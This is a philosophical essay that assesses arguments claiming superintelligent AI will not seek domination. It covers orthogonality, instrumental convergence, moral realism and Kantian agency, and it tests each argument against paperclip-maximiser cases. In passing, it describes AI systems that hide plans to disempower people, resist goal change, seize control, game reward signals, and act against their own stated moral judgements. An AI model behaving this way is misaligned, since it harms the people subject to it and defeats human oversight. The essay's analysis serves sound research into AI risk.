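# Whether arguments from the structure of reality can establish that superintelligent systems will not pursue domination

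## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in practically every cognitive field. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) lists scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among these fields. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify because it was good only at chess. The scientific community does not qualify either, because it is too loosely joined to count as one intellect.

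Many people worry that a superintelligence would take control of humanity's future. Most answers concern engineering, such as how to train, supervise or switch off such a system. Some philosophers, scientists and forum writers argue instead that the worry is mistaken however anyone builds the system, because of what intelligence, morality, consciousness, cooperation or physics is like. These are arguments from the structure of reality. Their main premises are usually a priori, meaning that people defend them by reasoning, without observing the particular systems.

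For example, Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* argues that evolution gave living things a survival instinct, which leads to the impulse to dominate others. It concludes that artificial intelligence has neither the instinct nor the impulse because it never needed to evolve.

Laid out in steps, the reasoning has a form that recurs throughout the debate:

1. A general truth about minds, morality or nature. (The impulse to dominate comes from natural selection.)
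2. A linking premise, which connects that truth to the AI systems people actually build. (Engineers do not make AI systems by natural selection, and nothing else in the making of them leads to domination.)
3. The conclusion that a superintelligence will not dominate humanity.

The linking premise in this example requires both that AI systems have no ancestors who fought over food and mates and that no other process gives a machine a reason to take control. Someone could accept the whole story about human evolution and still doubt the second claim.

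Another version of the argument relies almost entirely on its general truth. *The Superwisdom Thesis*, a forum essay, claims that any system capable of repeatedly improving itself must recognise logical, aesthetic and ethical patterns through one unified faculty. It argues that such a system could not keep goals that contradict what it recognises, and so becomes benign through "architectural inevitability". This version hardly needs a linking premise, because the general truth already covers every self-improving system anyone could build. However, that makes the general truth very broad, and a reader who doubts that recognising logic and recognising ethics go together has no reason to follow the argument further.

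### Three strengths of conclusion

"A superintelligence will not dominate" can mean that domination is impossible, that it is unlikely for any superintelligence, or that it is unlikely for systems developed from today's language models. People switch between these claims, even though an argument that strongly supports one can fail to support another.

Showing that domination is impossible requires a necessary truth, meaning one that holds for every superintelligence that could exist. Examples of well-behaved AI systems could not establish such a truth, however many there were. A coherent description of one superintelligence that dominates would be enough to refute it. A successful proof would be very valuable, because developers could then build any superintelligence they liked without risking domination.

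The claim that domination is unlikely for any superintelligence can be true despite a few exceptions, but judging it requires a way of assigning probabilities to possible minds. *We're not on track to explore the whole design space* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, imagines a crowd of equally intelligent agents drawn at random from all possible designs. It guesses that the ruthless agents would win under harsh competition, but also asks how anyone would do the drawing. There is no agreed method for picking a mind at random, and different methods will give different odds. A mechanism that pushes minds toward restraint from nearly any starting point could take the place of such a method, and several of the arguments from the structure of reality are attempts to describe one.

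The claim about language models, which are trained on vast amounts of human text and underlie assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT, is much narrower. It matters, according to the same essay, because computing costs and the habit of building on earlier work mean that developers will probably explore only a tiny fraction of the possible designs. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) credit the AI researcher Ben Goertzel with the related point that safety depends on the goals future systems actually have, and that human intentions, technical limits and training materials will constrain those goals.

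Support for this narrower claim has to come largely from observation. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports a small example in which a language model played a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. Asked whether it would infect all living humans with tumours to speed up the research, the model refused and gave the ordinary moral reasons. This is decent evidence of moral understanding but weak evidence about motives because, as the paper concedes, a system that wanted to disempower people would be unlikely to help its goals by announcing the plan.

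If domination is impossible, the weaker conclusions follow. But a claim about possible minds on average settles little about language models. Even if ninety-nine in a hundred possible superintelligences would leave humanity alone, the descendants of language models could be among the exceptions, perhaps because they learned from the writings of a species that does dominate. Equally, if most possible superintelligences were dangerous, those descended from language models could still be the mildest.

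### What counts as domination

Domination here means lasting power over what humans can do, held without their consent, whether or not the holder uses it cruelly. The core of this definition comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who has worked to revive a Roman idea of freedom. The Romans called a slave's master *dominus* and considered the slave unfree no matter how much the master allowed.

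In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) first defines domination for a single choice. Another agent interferes with a person's choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. The person is dominated in that choice insofar as another agent has the power to interfere "at will, or more or less at will", even if the agent never uses that power. Pettit's example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but who, at election time, lets the worker say anything. The worker can speak freely only because the employer allows it, so the employer still controls the choice.

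Domination would be a weak complaint if it covered power over trivial choices, so Pettit says that domination of a *person*, as opposed to a choice, concerns the basic liberties, such as managing one's own affairs, associating with others or moving house. People have enough security in these liberties when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, which Pettit calls the eyeball test. Someone can be dominated without knowing it, although the dominating agent must know of its own power. A superintelligence that secretly made itself impossible to resist would therefore dominate people from then on, even before anyone noticed.

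Philosophers disagree about whether domination consists in having a certain power or in exercising it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Domination*, 2018). The view that having the power is enough faces a problem known as cheap domination. Any professor's students could gang up and drive the professor out of the classroom, yet it would be silly to say that they dominate the professor. One republican answer is to count only groups that have already worked out how to act together, or are poised to. By similar reasoning, an AI system that could take control whenever it chose dominates its operators, but one that could do so only if they made a string of improbable mistakes does not.

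Three cases show how much ground the definition covers.

The first is extermination, the most extreme form of interference, because it leaves people with no options at all. A superintelligence able to kill everyone at will already has dominating power over them while they are alive, and killing them is a use of that power. The word "lasting" fits a little awkwardly, since the power ends once everyone is dead.

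A harsh ruler might keep people alive, perhaps because it needs their labour, and punish them when they disobey. Any sensible account of domination includes this case.

The hard case is a kind guardian that cures diseases, prevents wars and almost never interferes, but that nobody can remove. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's theory to this case, starting from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's remark in 1970 that if people were lucky, the machines might keep them as pets. "The pets of kind owners are still pets," Sparrow replies. A guardian that interferes only in people's interests is a benevolent dictator, and on Pettit's account power is compatible with freedom only where those subject to it can effectively contest its use. Asking people what they want and listening to them would not solve the problem, because citizens who consult with a government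 can overthrow it as a last resort, and nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. Sparrow concludes that even a guardian certain never to want to harm anyone would still dominate, because it could do the harm if it wanted to. Only a machine that was unable to act against human interests would not dominate, and Sparrow doubts both that people could build one and that it would count as a genuine agent.

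Luck (2024) replies in *Freedom, AI and God* that Sparrow's reasoning applies too broadly. If God takes the place of the friendly AI, the argument implies that people should not want God to exist, so anyone who hopes there is a God must reject one of its premises. Luck adds that philosophers do not usually deny God's agency because a perfectly good being cannot form immoral desires, so a machine with fixed good intentions might also be an agent. These are reasons to ask whether life under a kind guardian would be so bad, but they don't reduce the guardian's power, and the guardian still counts as dominating on the definition above. People's past agreement to the arrangement would not help much either, because consent that nobody can withdraw is a poor sort of consent and children born later never gave it.

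An argument can therefore exclude extermination without excluding either the harsh ruler or the guardian. A superintelligence that found living humans fascinating and irreplaceable would not kill them all, but it might well fence them in, as a conservationist does with the last herd of a rare animal. An argument from compassion would exclude the harsh ruler too, but compassion is no reason to give up the guardian's position and might be a reason to seek it. Some reassuring forecasts openly include AI control. In an August 2025 interview that The Singju Post (2025) transcribed, the former Google executive Mo Gawdat said that fully handing over to AI is "going to be our salvation", because human stupidity is a greater danger than machine intelligence.

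### Intelligence, goals and means

Many of the reassuring arguments try to infer a mind's motives from its intelligence. The standard obstacle is the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states it as the claim that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. On this view, a superintelligence could care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

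Bostrom qualifies the thesis in several ways that people tend to overlook in later debates. By "intelligence" he means only skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about pains that will fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that and says only that such a man could still plan superbly. He also allows exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a very complex goal, and a mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Finally, the thesis is about what is logically possible, so it does not imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligence whichever goal they picked.

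The thesis draws partly on David Hume's view of motivation. As Bostrom describes that view, beliefs alone, even beliefs about what is good, cannot move anyone to act, because action also requires a desire. If so, a superintelligence could learn all the moral facts and still not be moved to act on them. But Bostrom denies that the thesis depends on Hume, and offers three ways it could hold even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves. The agent might have standing desires strong enough to override those beliefs. It might be highly intelligent without having those beliefs. Or it might be so alien that it has nothing corresponding to human belief and desire.

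If the orthogonality thesis is true, no argument about motives can show that domination is impossible, since some possible superintelligence would have domination as its final goal. Arguments from physical limits or stronger rivals are unaffected, because they concern a system's abilities rather than its goals. The thesis is also not a claim about how likely any goal is. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes a similarly modest point about trained systems: training a very capable system does not *guarantee* that it will care about human welfare or be averse to power.

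Optimists sometimes appeal to the same independence. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* observes that intelligence alone doesn't dictate goals, and asks why an AI not shaped by natural selection would want to dominate anyone. This removes one bad reason to expect hostility, but also a reason to expect kindness.

Bostrom distinguished moral knowledge from motive as early as 2003. To the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking, he wrote, a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in the quality of its moral thinking, but its designers would choose its original motivations. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) examined three ways intelligence might improve conduct: good behaviour might serve the system's interests, a benevolent disposition might persist, or the system might come to value human welfare for its own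 sake. They judged each route insufficient or unlikely to arise without deliberate design.

The instrumental convergence thesis is the companion to orthogonality and the main premise of the opposite argument, that any superintelligence will seek power. An instrumental goal is something a system pursues because it helps with another goal. Bostrom holds that staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, becoming smarter, improving technology and acquiring resources would help with a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Even a system that only wants to count grains of sand could use more computers. The thesis applies most clearly to a singleton, a single decision-maker with no rival able to check it, and Bostrom allows that the presence of other powerful agents complicates matters in ways nobody fully understands. The thesis has both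 formal defences and serious critics. Like the reassuring arguments, it needs a linking premise, in this case that the systems people build will have goals of the relevant kind.

### The arguments in circulation

The reassuring arguments fall into six families. The first starts from morality, and holds that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is right and act on it, or that intelligence carries values within it, as *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) maintains. The second holds that a being able to take up every creature's point of view would not want to harm any of them, although Pearce (2019), in *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, warns that such benevolence need not favour humans in their present form. The third is that cooperation beats conquest in the long run. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* makes this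 argument and accepts that it would count against it if smarter artificial agents betrayed one another more often. The fourth is that a superintelligence would restrain itself because it might be living in someone else's simulation, or because distant civilisations might respond to what it does. The fifth argues from physics and computation that no system could achieve domination, whatever it wants. The sixth is the Scientific American argument that a machine that never evolved has no drive to dominate.

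*Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) provides data on how often people use such arguments in one influential setting, the interview programme *Lex Fridman Podcast*. The study, first posted in December 2025 and since extended, covers 493 episodes from April 2018 to March 2026. A group of language models broke each guest's remarks about AI into chains of premises that end in a conclusion. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the chains and had no reservations about 196. The study found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral.

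Six of the optimists' chains, from five speakers, relied on the absence of evolved drives in AI. Four held that genuine intelligence rules out single-minded catastrophic goals. Three appealed to the curiosity or indifference of advanced AIs, three to rivalry among them, and three to computational irreducibility, the idea that there is no shortcut to predicting certain complex systems. Together these make up at most nineteen of the 87 optimistic chains, or about a fifth. The most common optimistic argument, used in ten chains, was that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, and it has held up less well than the others. These figures show that prominent speakers regularly use the arguments, but they are weak evidence of how many people believe them, because podcast guests are not a representative sample of the public.

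Truong and colleagues also traced where opposing chains first disagree. Causal premises accounted for 40.1 per cent of these root disagreements, compared with the 28.6 per cent expected from their share of all premises. Value judgements accounted for 11.1 per cent, compared with an expected 16.6. The two sides mostly agree that extinction would be terrible but disagree about what causes what. For instance, the six chains about evolved drives conflict with fourteen pessimistic chains in which a misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity, often after developing self-preservation and resource acquisition as subgoals. These pessimistic chains do not require a history of natural selection.

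## Whether greater intelligence brings moral goals

People who expect a superintelligence to be good because it is intelligent usually give one of two arguments. One is that intelligence includes judging which goals are worth having, so a superintelligence would give up a pointless or cruel goal. The other is that moral truths exist, a superintelligence would know them, and knowing them would motivate it to act on them.

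Both arguments are easiest to test on the paperclip maximiser, an example Bostrom made famous. It is an imaginary superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, so it turns all available matter, including people, into paperclips. If either argument works, such a machine is impossible, or at least very unlikely.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

A careful version of the argument about judging goals appears in an objection to the usual case for worrying about AI. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct that case as follows:

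1. People may well build a superintelligence, and they would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI could bring about the end of humanity.

They accept both premises, each on its most charitable reading, but object that these readings use "intelligence" in different senses. Premise 1 is plausible for general intelligence, which is human intelligence to a greater degree. Premise 2, the orthogonality thesis, is plausible for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

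Müller and Cannon doubt that one meaning of "intelligence" can serve for both premises. Suppose premise 2 is about general intelligence. Humans can reflect on their goals, and someone brought up to care only about counting sand grains could reconsider. Müller and Cannon ask what would stop a superintelligence from doing the same. Now suppose premise 1 is about instrumental intelligence. Go programs already beat every human and threaten nobody, because they process nothing beyond the board. A dangerous Go program would have to consider facts outside the game, such as that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon regard this wider view as a mark of general intelligence. They compare a foot soldier, who works out how to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep deciding what the problem is and may choose to lose a battle. If a machine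 can consider killing its opponents, they see no reason why it would not also ask whether winning at Go matters.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals, since it would outdo people at ethical reasoning, among other fields. He is unsure how often it would do so, but he thinks it would rarely change those goals as a result.

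Suppose a paperclip maximiser compares its current goal with the goal of protecting ecosystems. Its only standard for judging which is better is the number of paperclips each would produce. Switching would produce fewer, so by that standard it would be a mistake. Dung, a philosopher who defends the orthogonality thesis, gives a more everyday example in a summary of his work for general readers. A footballer who wants his team to win has a reason not to let that goal change, because he might end up playing for the other side.

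In exceptional cases, an AI would change its final goal. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that orders the paperclip maximiser to adopt the goal of protecting ecosystems. If the maximiser obeys, the stronger AI will build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. If it refuses, the stronger AI will destroy it and every paperclip in reach. The maximiser obeys and really does change its final goal, because doing so leads to more paperclips.

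Häggström explains why the Go machine could think of murder and not of morality by distinguishing the ability to consider a thought from the ability to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider anything a human can, but its greater intelligence would make it less likely to reach false conclusions, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" just means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then "killing all humans is bad, other things being equal" is false, and a highly intelligent machine will not conclude that it is true.

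Müller and Cannon use "bad" differently, relative to a standard that applies to the machine whatever it wants. Häggström admits that his defence is partly circular if such a standard exists. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked him why the paperclip maximiser could not rise above its narrow outlook. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. He now concedes that this answer assumes the disputed claim that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal of that kind.

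Müller and Cannon are right that a superintelligence, as people normally use the word, would be able to question its goals, but it doesn't follow that it would end up with good ones. People often reconsider a goal when it conflicts with something they already care about more, as when a parent gives up a career for the sake of a child. A mind with a single final goal has no other concern to weigh against it, and a mind with several bad goals might resolve conflicts between them badly. Real AI systems may well have a jumble of goals, as people do. Reflection could then change those goals a great deal, for better or worse depending on what they were to begin with.

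### Learning morality along with everything else

*Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (Railton, 2020) explores the possibility that a mind cannot become generally intelligent without acquiring moral concern. If engineers added ethics to a finished intelligence as a separate part, someone could remove it without impairing the intelligence. But if the abilities to respond to evidence and to ethical considerations depend on the same underlying capacity, removing one would damage the other.

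Railton's main model is the human infant. By nine months, infants can work out other people's goals from their behaviour. They later learn that others may want, believe and see different things than they do, because a child who assumes that everyone shares her outlook predicts people badly. By three or four, children will question a rule from an adult in authority if they think it is unfair or harmful. Railton also cites evidence that psychopaths have trouble with attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes, including for themselves.

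The evidence about psychopaths is suggestive, but it concerns one species, and a single fault in the development of a human brain could produce both the callousness and the poor planning. Railton also accepts that manipulative, "Machiavellian" people can be quite intelligent and do well for a long time. He replies that they live off communities of more trusting people and could not build such communities themselves. For example, self-driving cars that pool their data would learn to drive safely much faster than cars that hoard it for advantage. That seems right, but a superintelligence could pool data among copies of itself without earning any human's trust.

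The infant studies have a different limitation. Railton says that an artificial system could serve the same function as empathy if it modelled other people's inner states well and also gave their goals weight for their own sake. The need to predict people explains why a learner would come to model their inner states, but not why it would give their goals weight. A con artist, for example, has to know what his victims want, but he doesn't need to give their wishes any weight.

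Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), replies along these lines to Railton and to Müller and Cannon. Under the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligence might give the best answers to moral questions and write the best ethics papers, but it need not care about the answers. Dung also considers the objection that humans revise their final goals. One reply is that the human counterparts of a machine's final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't reason themselves out of. The other is that humans and machines may differ. The first reply is rather weak, since people have starved themselves for a cause. The second is stronger, because anyone who argues from human development to all possible minds has to show that machines will develop in the same way.

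Railton's idea is more plausible as a claim about what is likely than about what is necessary. Dung reads him as saying only that systems would acquire moral abilities by default, and notes that this is compatible with the orthogonality thesis as literally stated.

### A machine that has to work out its own goal

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) tries to show how a machine that doesn't care about morality at first could reason its way to a better goal. He argues mostly from claims that Bostrom accepts.

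Complex goals are too vague for anyone to program in full. Even "make paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that can never hold paper because the machine has used up all the paper and people. So a superintelligence with a complex goal would have to learn what that goal is. The apparent difficulty is that if the machine corrects its final goal by some further standard, that standard was its real final goal all along, and if it has no such standard, the change is arbitrary. Petersen's solution is coherence, meaning how well a set of beliefs and aims fits together. He thinks coherence is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal in its own right.

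Petersen derives the ethics from the machine's relation to other agents. A machine with coherent plans has to cooperate with its future selves. But software can copy, split and merge, so there is no sharp line between a machine's future self and a separate successor that carries on its purpose. Petersen applies the same reasoning to the machine's origins. The machine is itself the successor of its human designers, so its own goal depends partly on their purposes, and they presumably wanted *useful* paperclips. The designers' goals, in turn, are not sharply separate from other people's. The machine therefore ends up looking for the most coherent way to fit everyone's goals together, and Petersen thinks that this plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

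Petersen himself added the step backwards, from successors to predecessors, and it is the weakest step. A machine has a reason to care what its successors will do, because they will determine whether its goal is achieved, but it has no similar reason to adopt its predecessors' purposes. The heir to a family firm may know exactly what the founder wanted and sell the firm anyway. Two agents can also differ even if there is no sharp line between them. And a machine could make conflicting goals coherent by discarding the human ones.

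Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. He says that if a superintelligence could have a simple goal that it did not need to learn, "we would still be in serious trouble".

### From hexagons to human beings

*The Superwisdom Thesis*, which the inventor Max Abecassis wrote with the language model Claude Sonnet 4, presents the most extreme version of the idea that intelligence includes good judgement. It starts with geometry. Hexagons divide a surface with less wall than squares or triangles, and a sphere holds the most volume for its surface area. (The essay's figure for the material hexagons save over squares is 15 per cent, but the true figure is about 7.) These facts hold for everyone, and any good problem-solver will eventually find them.

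The essay calls such efficient patterns objectively valuable, then extends the term to anything that creates or sustains complex systems whose parts work well together. Humans qualify because of their romantic sensibility, their inventiveness and their families that span generations. Since a single faculty supposedly detects all these patterns, a superintelligence that admired honeycomb would have to admire humanity too, and could not coherently destroy it.

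The essay's argument first goes wrong with efficient shapes, because a shape is efficient only for a given purpose. A hexagon is efficient for storing honey with little wax, while a sphere is the worst shape for a radiator, which needs a lot of surface. A mind that knew all of geometry would know which shape suits which purpose, but would have learned nothing about which purposes to have. When the essay turns to human beings, it uses "valuable" to mean something like "wrong to destroy" instead of "efficient for a given purpose", and no theorem about shapes shows that anything is wrong to destroy. One reader made much the same point in the comments, agreeing that a superintelligence could recognise elegance but denying that elegance makes anything inherently valuable.

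The essay answers that seeing that a design is inefficient is enough to motivate a mind to improve it, because the mind also sees that the design should be improved. But a mind will be motivated only if it wants what the improved design would achieve.

Morari (2026) makes a more disciplined attempt in *Intelligence Entails Ethics*, calling the paperclip maximiser a logical contradiction. Morari defines intelligence as the capacity to pursue goals effectively in complex environments. To control the world, Morari argues, a system needs an accurate model of it, including the system itself and everything it depends on. A system that understood this dependence would take care of what it depends on, and Morari regards this concern as ethical thinking.

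Morari anticipates the objection that people often know what is right and don't do it. His example is a smoker who knows that smoking kills. He considers the smoker's failure to act on that knowledge a lack of intelligence, and argues that a superintelligence would not fail in this way.

This argument works for the smoker because the smoker wants to live. A paperclip maximiser that knows its plan will kill people has no wish for them to live, so its actions can be fully consistent with its knowledge. Morari argues that a superintelligence would always need a working environment. Even if that is true, it would have a reason to maintain that environment but no particular reason to leave the people in it free, just as farmers depend on their cattle but still confine them.

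Anyone may define "intelligence" to include good goals, which makes every superintelligence good by definition. Engineers might still build a machine that outdoes all humans at science, strategy and persuasion and has terrible goals. Under the new definition that machine would be supremely competent but not superintelligent, and it would be just as dangerous. The argument now depends on showing that every supremely competent machine will also be intelligent in the richer sense. The new definition also makes the claim impossible to test, because whenever a very capable machine did something appalling, a defender could say that it was not truly intelligent. *The Superwisdom Thesis* does this in advance when it says that a system that finds no way to expand without destroying what is valuable on Earth "fails as superintelligence".

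Morari denies having rigged the definition. He says he has only completed the one his opponents use, and he challenges them to explain how anyone could build a world-controlling machine without ethical thinking. The challenge is reasonable because the paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment, not an engineering plan, although the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has tried to construct such agents on paper. But the lack of a blueprint would not show that such a machine is logically contradictory.

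### The argument from moral truth

The second argument does not need a special definition of intelligence. Häggström, who is sceptical of it, calls the combination of views behind it the Moral Realism Tall Order. It runs:

1. There are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks. (Moral realism.)
2. These truths are knowable, and a superintelligence would know them.
3. Necessarily, whoever sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something has some motivation to do it. (Moral internalism.)
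4. So a superintelligence would have some motivation to do what it morally ought to do.

The argument looks valid. Premises 1 and 2 imply that the machine has moral knowledge, and premise 3 implies that this knowledge motivates it. The argument does not depend on how the machine was built. *Against Coercion* (2026) likewise concludes that if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, it will align with objective values whether or not its designers want it to. But the same paper points out that people can break moral laws, unlike physical ones, and that they deserve praise and blame only because they can. If genuine moral agents can break moral laws, then being a genuine moral agent does not guarantee good behaviour.

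Even if the argument is sound, the "some motivation" it establishes may be weak. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines internalism as a necessary link between a sincere moral judgement and "at least a minimal motivation". A minimal motive can lose to a stronger one, as when someone feels that they ought to give to charity but buys a car instead. Many internalists also accept only a conditional version, in which the link holds for people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither. The argument supports a prediction of good conduct only if moral motives reliably outweigh competing ones.

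Dung reports figures on how many experts accept the premises from the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers. Among specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, 65.35 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism. On motivation, 41.18 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism, and 44.80 per cent favoured externalism, the view that someone can sincerely judge an act to be right without being motivated to do it.

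The shares for realism and internalism are compatible with anything from about 7 to about 41 per cent of these specialists holding both views. If a philosopher's opinion on one question had no bearing on their opinion on the other, the figure would be about 27 per cent, the product of the two shares. Dung thinks it clear that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, in which case fewer than 27 per cent hold both. Views in this area do cluster. PhilPapers' *Highest linear correlations*, based on the 2009 survey, lists a correlation of 0.562 between moral realism and cognitivism, roughly the view that moral judgements express beliefs. No other pair of main answers on the list has a higher correlation.

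The share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that it is true, especially when the experts are evenly split. According to PhilPeople's *Moral motivation*, 41.01 per cent of the 1,429 philosophers of all kinds who answered the question in 2020 favoured internalism and 39.33 per cent externalism. Another 11.69 per cent were undecided, and 6.30 per cent found the question too unclear to answer. The survey used "internalism" for both strong and weak versions, and it didn't ask whether moral truths are knowable, so it gives no figure for premise 2. The results do show that realism and internalism are both respectable views, and that nobody should treat the pair as settled.

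### The amoralist and the machine that kills

Dung's main objection applies even if realism and strong internalism are both true. It relies on the idea of an amoralist, someone who understands morality very well but doesn't care about it. An example would be an ethics professor who writes excellent papers and gives wise advice but feels no motivation to do what she says people ought to do. Some psychopaths may be real amoralists.

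Externalists accept that the professor sincerely judges that she ought to keep her promises, yet has no motivation to keep them. Internalists hold that a sincere moral judgement always brings some motivation. They usually accept that people like the professor can exist, but say that she isn't really making moral judgements. She may use "wrong" to mean only what other people call wrong, or she may not fully grasp the word. The two camps can agree about everything she says, feels and does, and disagree only about whether to call her judgements moral.

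Suppose a superintelligence says that killing is wrong, explains why better than any philosopher could, and then turns everyone into paperclips without hesitation. An externalist would say that it knew killing was wrong and didn't care, while an internalist would say that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong. Everyone is dead either way, and Dung says the internalist's description "is not comforting."

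The case shows that the numbered argument seems valid only because it confuses two senses of "know". In premise 2, knowing moral truths can mean being able to work them out and state them, which great intelligence should make possible. But the amoralist knows moral truths in that sense without being motivated by them, so premise 3 does not apply to her. If knowing them instead means making sincere moral judgements in the internalist's sense, which already include a motive, premise 3 applies. There is then no longer any reason to believe premise 2, because whether a machine makes such judgements depends partly on what it wants.

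Even if the link between moral judgement and motive is a deep fact about the world and not just a matter of what words mean, as *Meta-ethics and AI* allows, it doesn't show that greater intelligence brings moral goals. If the judgement never occurs without the motive, a machine without the motive also lacks the judgement, and the question is still whether intelligence would give it both.

A defender could answer that the amoralist lacks some knowledge that a superintelligence would have. But if she can answer every moral question correctly, it is hard to say what she doesn't know. The most interesting suggestion is that she doesn't know what other people's suffering feels like, which is where Pearce's argument from consciousness begins. Some language models have called an act harmful when asked about it and carried it out anyway, so the gap between moral judgment and action also occurs in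 real systems.

Dung thinks that refuting the orthogonality thesis would require showing that a system needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities. He finds some evidence against such a need in reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system to earn as high a score as possible. The system's builders choose what earns points, and the system can become very good at earning them even when the scoring makes no sense. Some game-playing programs have learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of playing the game properly. Dung acknowledges that these tasks are narrow. Nobody knows whether every scoring rule could produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence. If only some could, intelligence would limit a system's possible goals, at least loosely.

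Häggström gives the argument from moral truth more credit than Dung does, because he considers a stronger version of it. Under his version of internalism, any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows the moral truth is *compelled* to act on it. He accepts that if this is true, the paperclip maximiser would give up paperclips and his own defence of the orthogonality thesis would mostly fail. He doubts that this version is true but thinks it deserves a probability above zero, which lowers the risk from AI without removing it.

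He also describes a picture from Armstrong, in which a mind's final goal moves through a space of possible goals as the mind reflects, until it settles somewhere. On the orthogonality thesis, it could settle almost anywhere. On the Tall Order, it could settle only on the goal that true morality prescribes. There might instead be a moderate number of places where it could settle, some much better for people than others. In that case, the outcome would depend on both the mind's reflection and the goal that engineers first gave the machine.

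### Whether reason itself rules out bad goals

A realist might try to show that some final goals are irrational. The usual example is Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. If his preference is irrational, the desire to turn people into paperclips might be irrational too, and a perfectly rational machine would not have it. Bostrom replies that the man could still plan superbly, whether or not his preference is irrational.

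Petersen builds on the philosopher Sharon Street's account of what living with this preference would be like. Street imagines a character called Hortense who, on a Friday, books a painful operation for the following Tuesday without full anaesthetic, to save a little money. Hortense knows that when Tuesday comes the pain will no longer be in the future, so she will be horrified and cancel. To prevent this, she has to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital, and she has to outwit her later self, who will remember every detail of the plan. Petersen concludes that Hortense fails by Bostrom's own standard, since an agent that is good at achieving its goals will try to keep them stable.

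However, Hortense's difficulty is that she wants one thing on Friday and the opposite on Tuesday. Street also describes someone who changes every Tuesday so that pain doesn't trouble him that day. He can be indifferent to future Tuesdays without his desires ever conflicting, and Petersen agrees that he is coherent. A paperclip maximiser is coherent too, because it always wants paperclips. So Street's cases give a reason to expect a superintelligence to have consistent goals, but not good ones. A realist may insist that some consistent goals are still irrational, but this raises the problem of the amoralist again, because a machine could agree that its goal is irrational by that standard and pursue it anyway.

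Followers of Immanuel Kant think that any agent with a consistent policy for acting is already bound by morality. Christine Korsgaard's version goes roughly like this. An agent that can step back from its desires needs a reason to act on any of them. When it treats its own choices as reasons, it values its capacity to choose. Valuing that capacity only in itself would be inconsistent, so it must respect the same capacity in others.

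If this argument worked, it would give the optimist what they need, because dominating people means failing to respect their capacity to choose. It would also answer the amoralist's objection, since the motive to act morally would come from being an agent at all.

Allan Gibbard objects to Korsgaard that a Caligula who wants as much suffering in the world as possible could be perfectly coherent. Caligula can value his own choices because they are his. The Kantian has to show that he contradicts himself when he gives no weight to anyone else's choices, and that contradiction is hard to find. A machine might not even value its choices because they are its own, since it could treat its capacity to choose as one more tool for making paperclips. Kantians can reply that such a machine is not a true agent. They may be right, but it could still take over the power grid and keep control of it.

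### What moral truth might recommend

Even if all these objections fail, and a superintelligence would find the moral truth and follow it, it might still take control, because the moral truth might require it to.

Häggström takes the starkest case from Bostrom. According to hedonistic utilitarianism, the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. If that theory is true, a superintelligence that follows it should convert as much matter as possible into "hedonium", whatever arrangement of matter yields the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are surely not that arrangement, so the machine would kill everyone, and it would be right to do so. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which the machine leaves the Milky Way to humans and converts the other hundred billion or so galaxies. But Häggström thinks people could arrange this only if they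 could choose the machine's values, which the Tall Order rules out.

Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they add that it might happen without harming anyone. Dung says that if extinction were morally good, people probably ought not to resist it. That may be right ethically, but it gives no reason to expect a moral superintelligence to leave humanity in charge.

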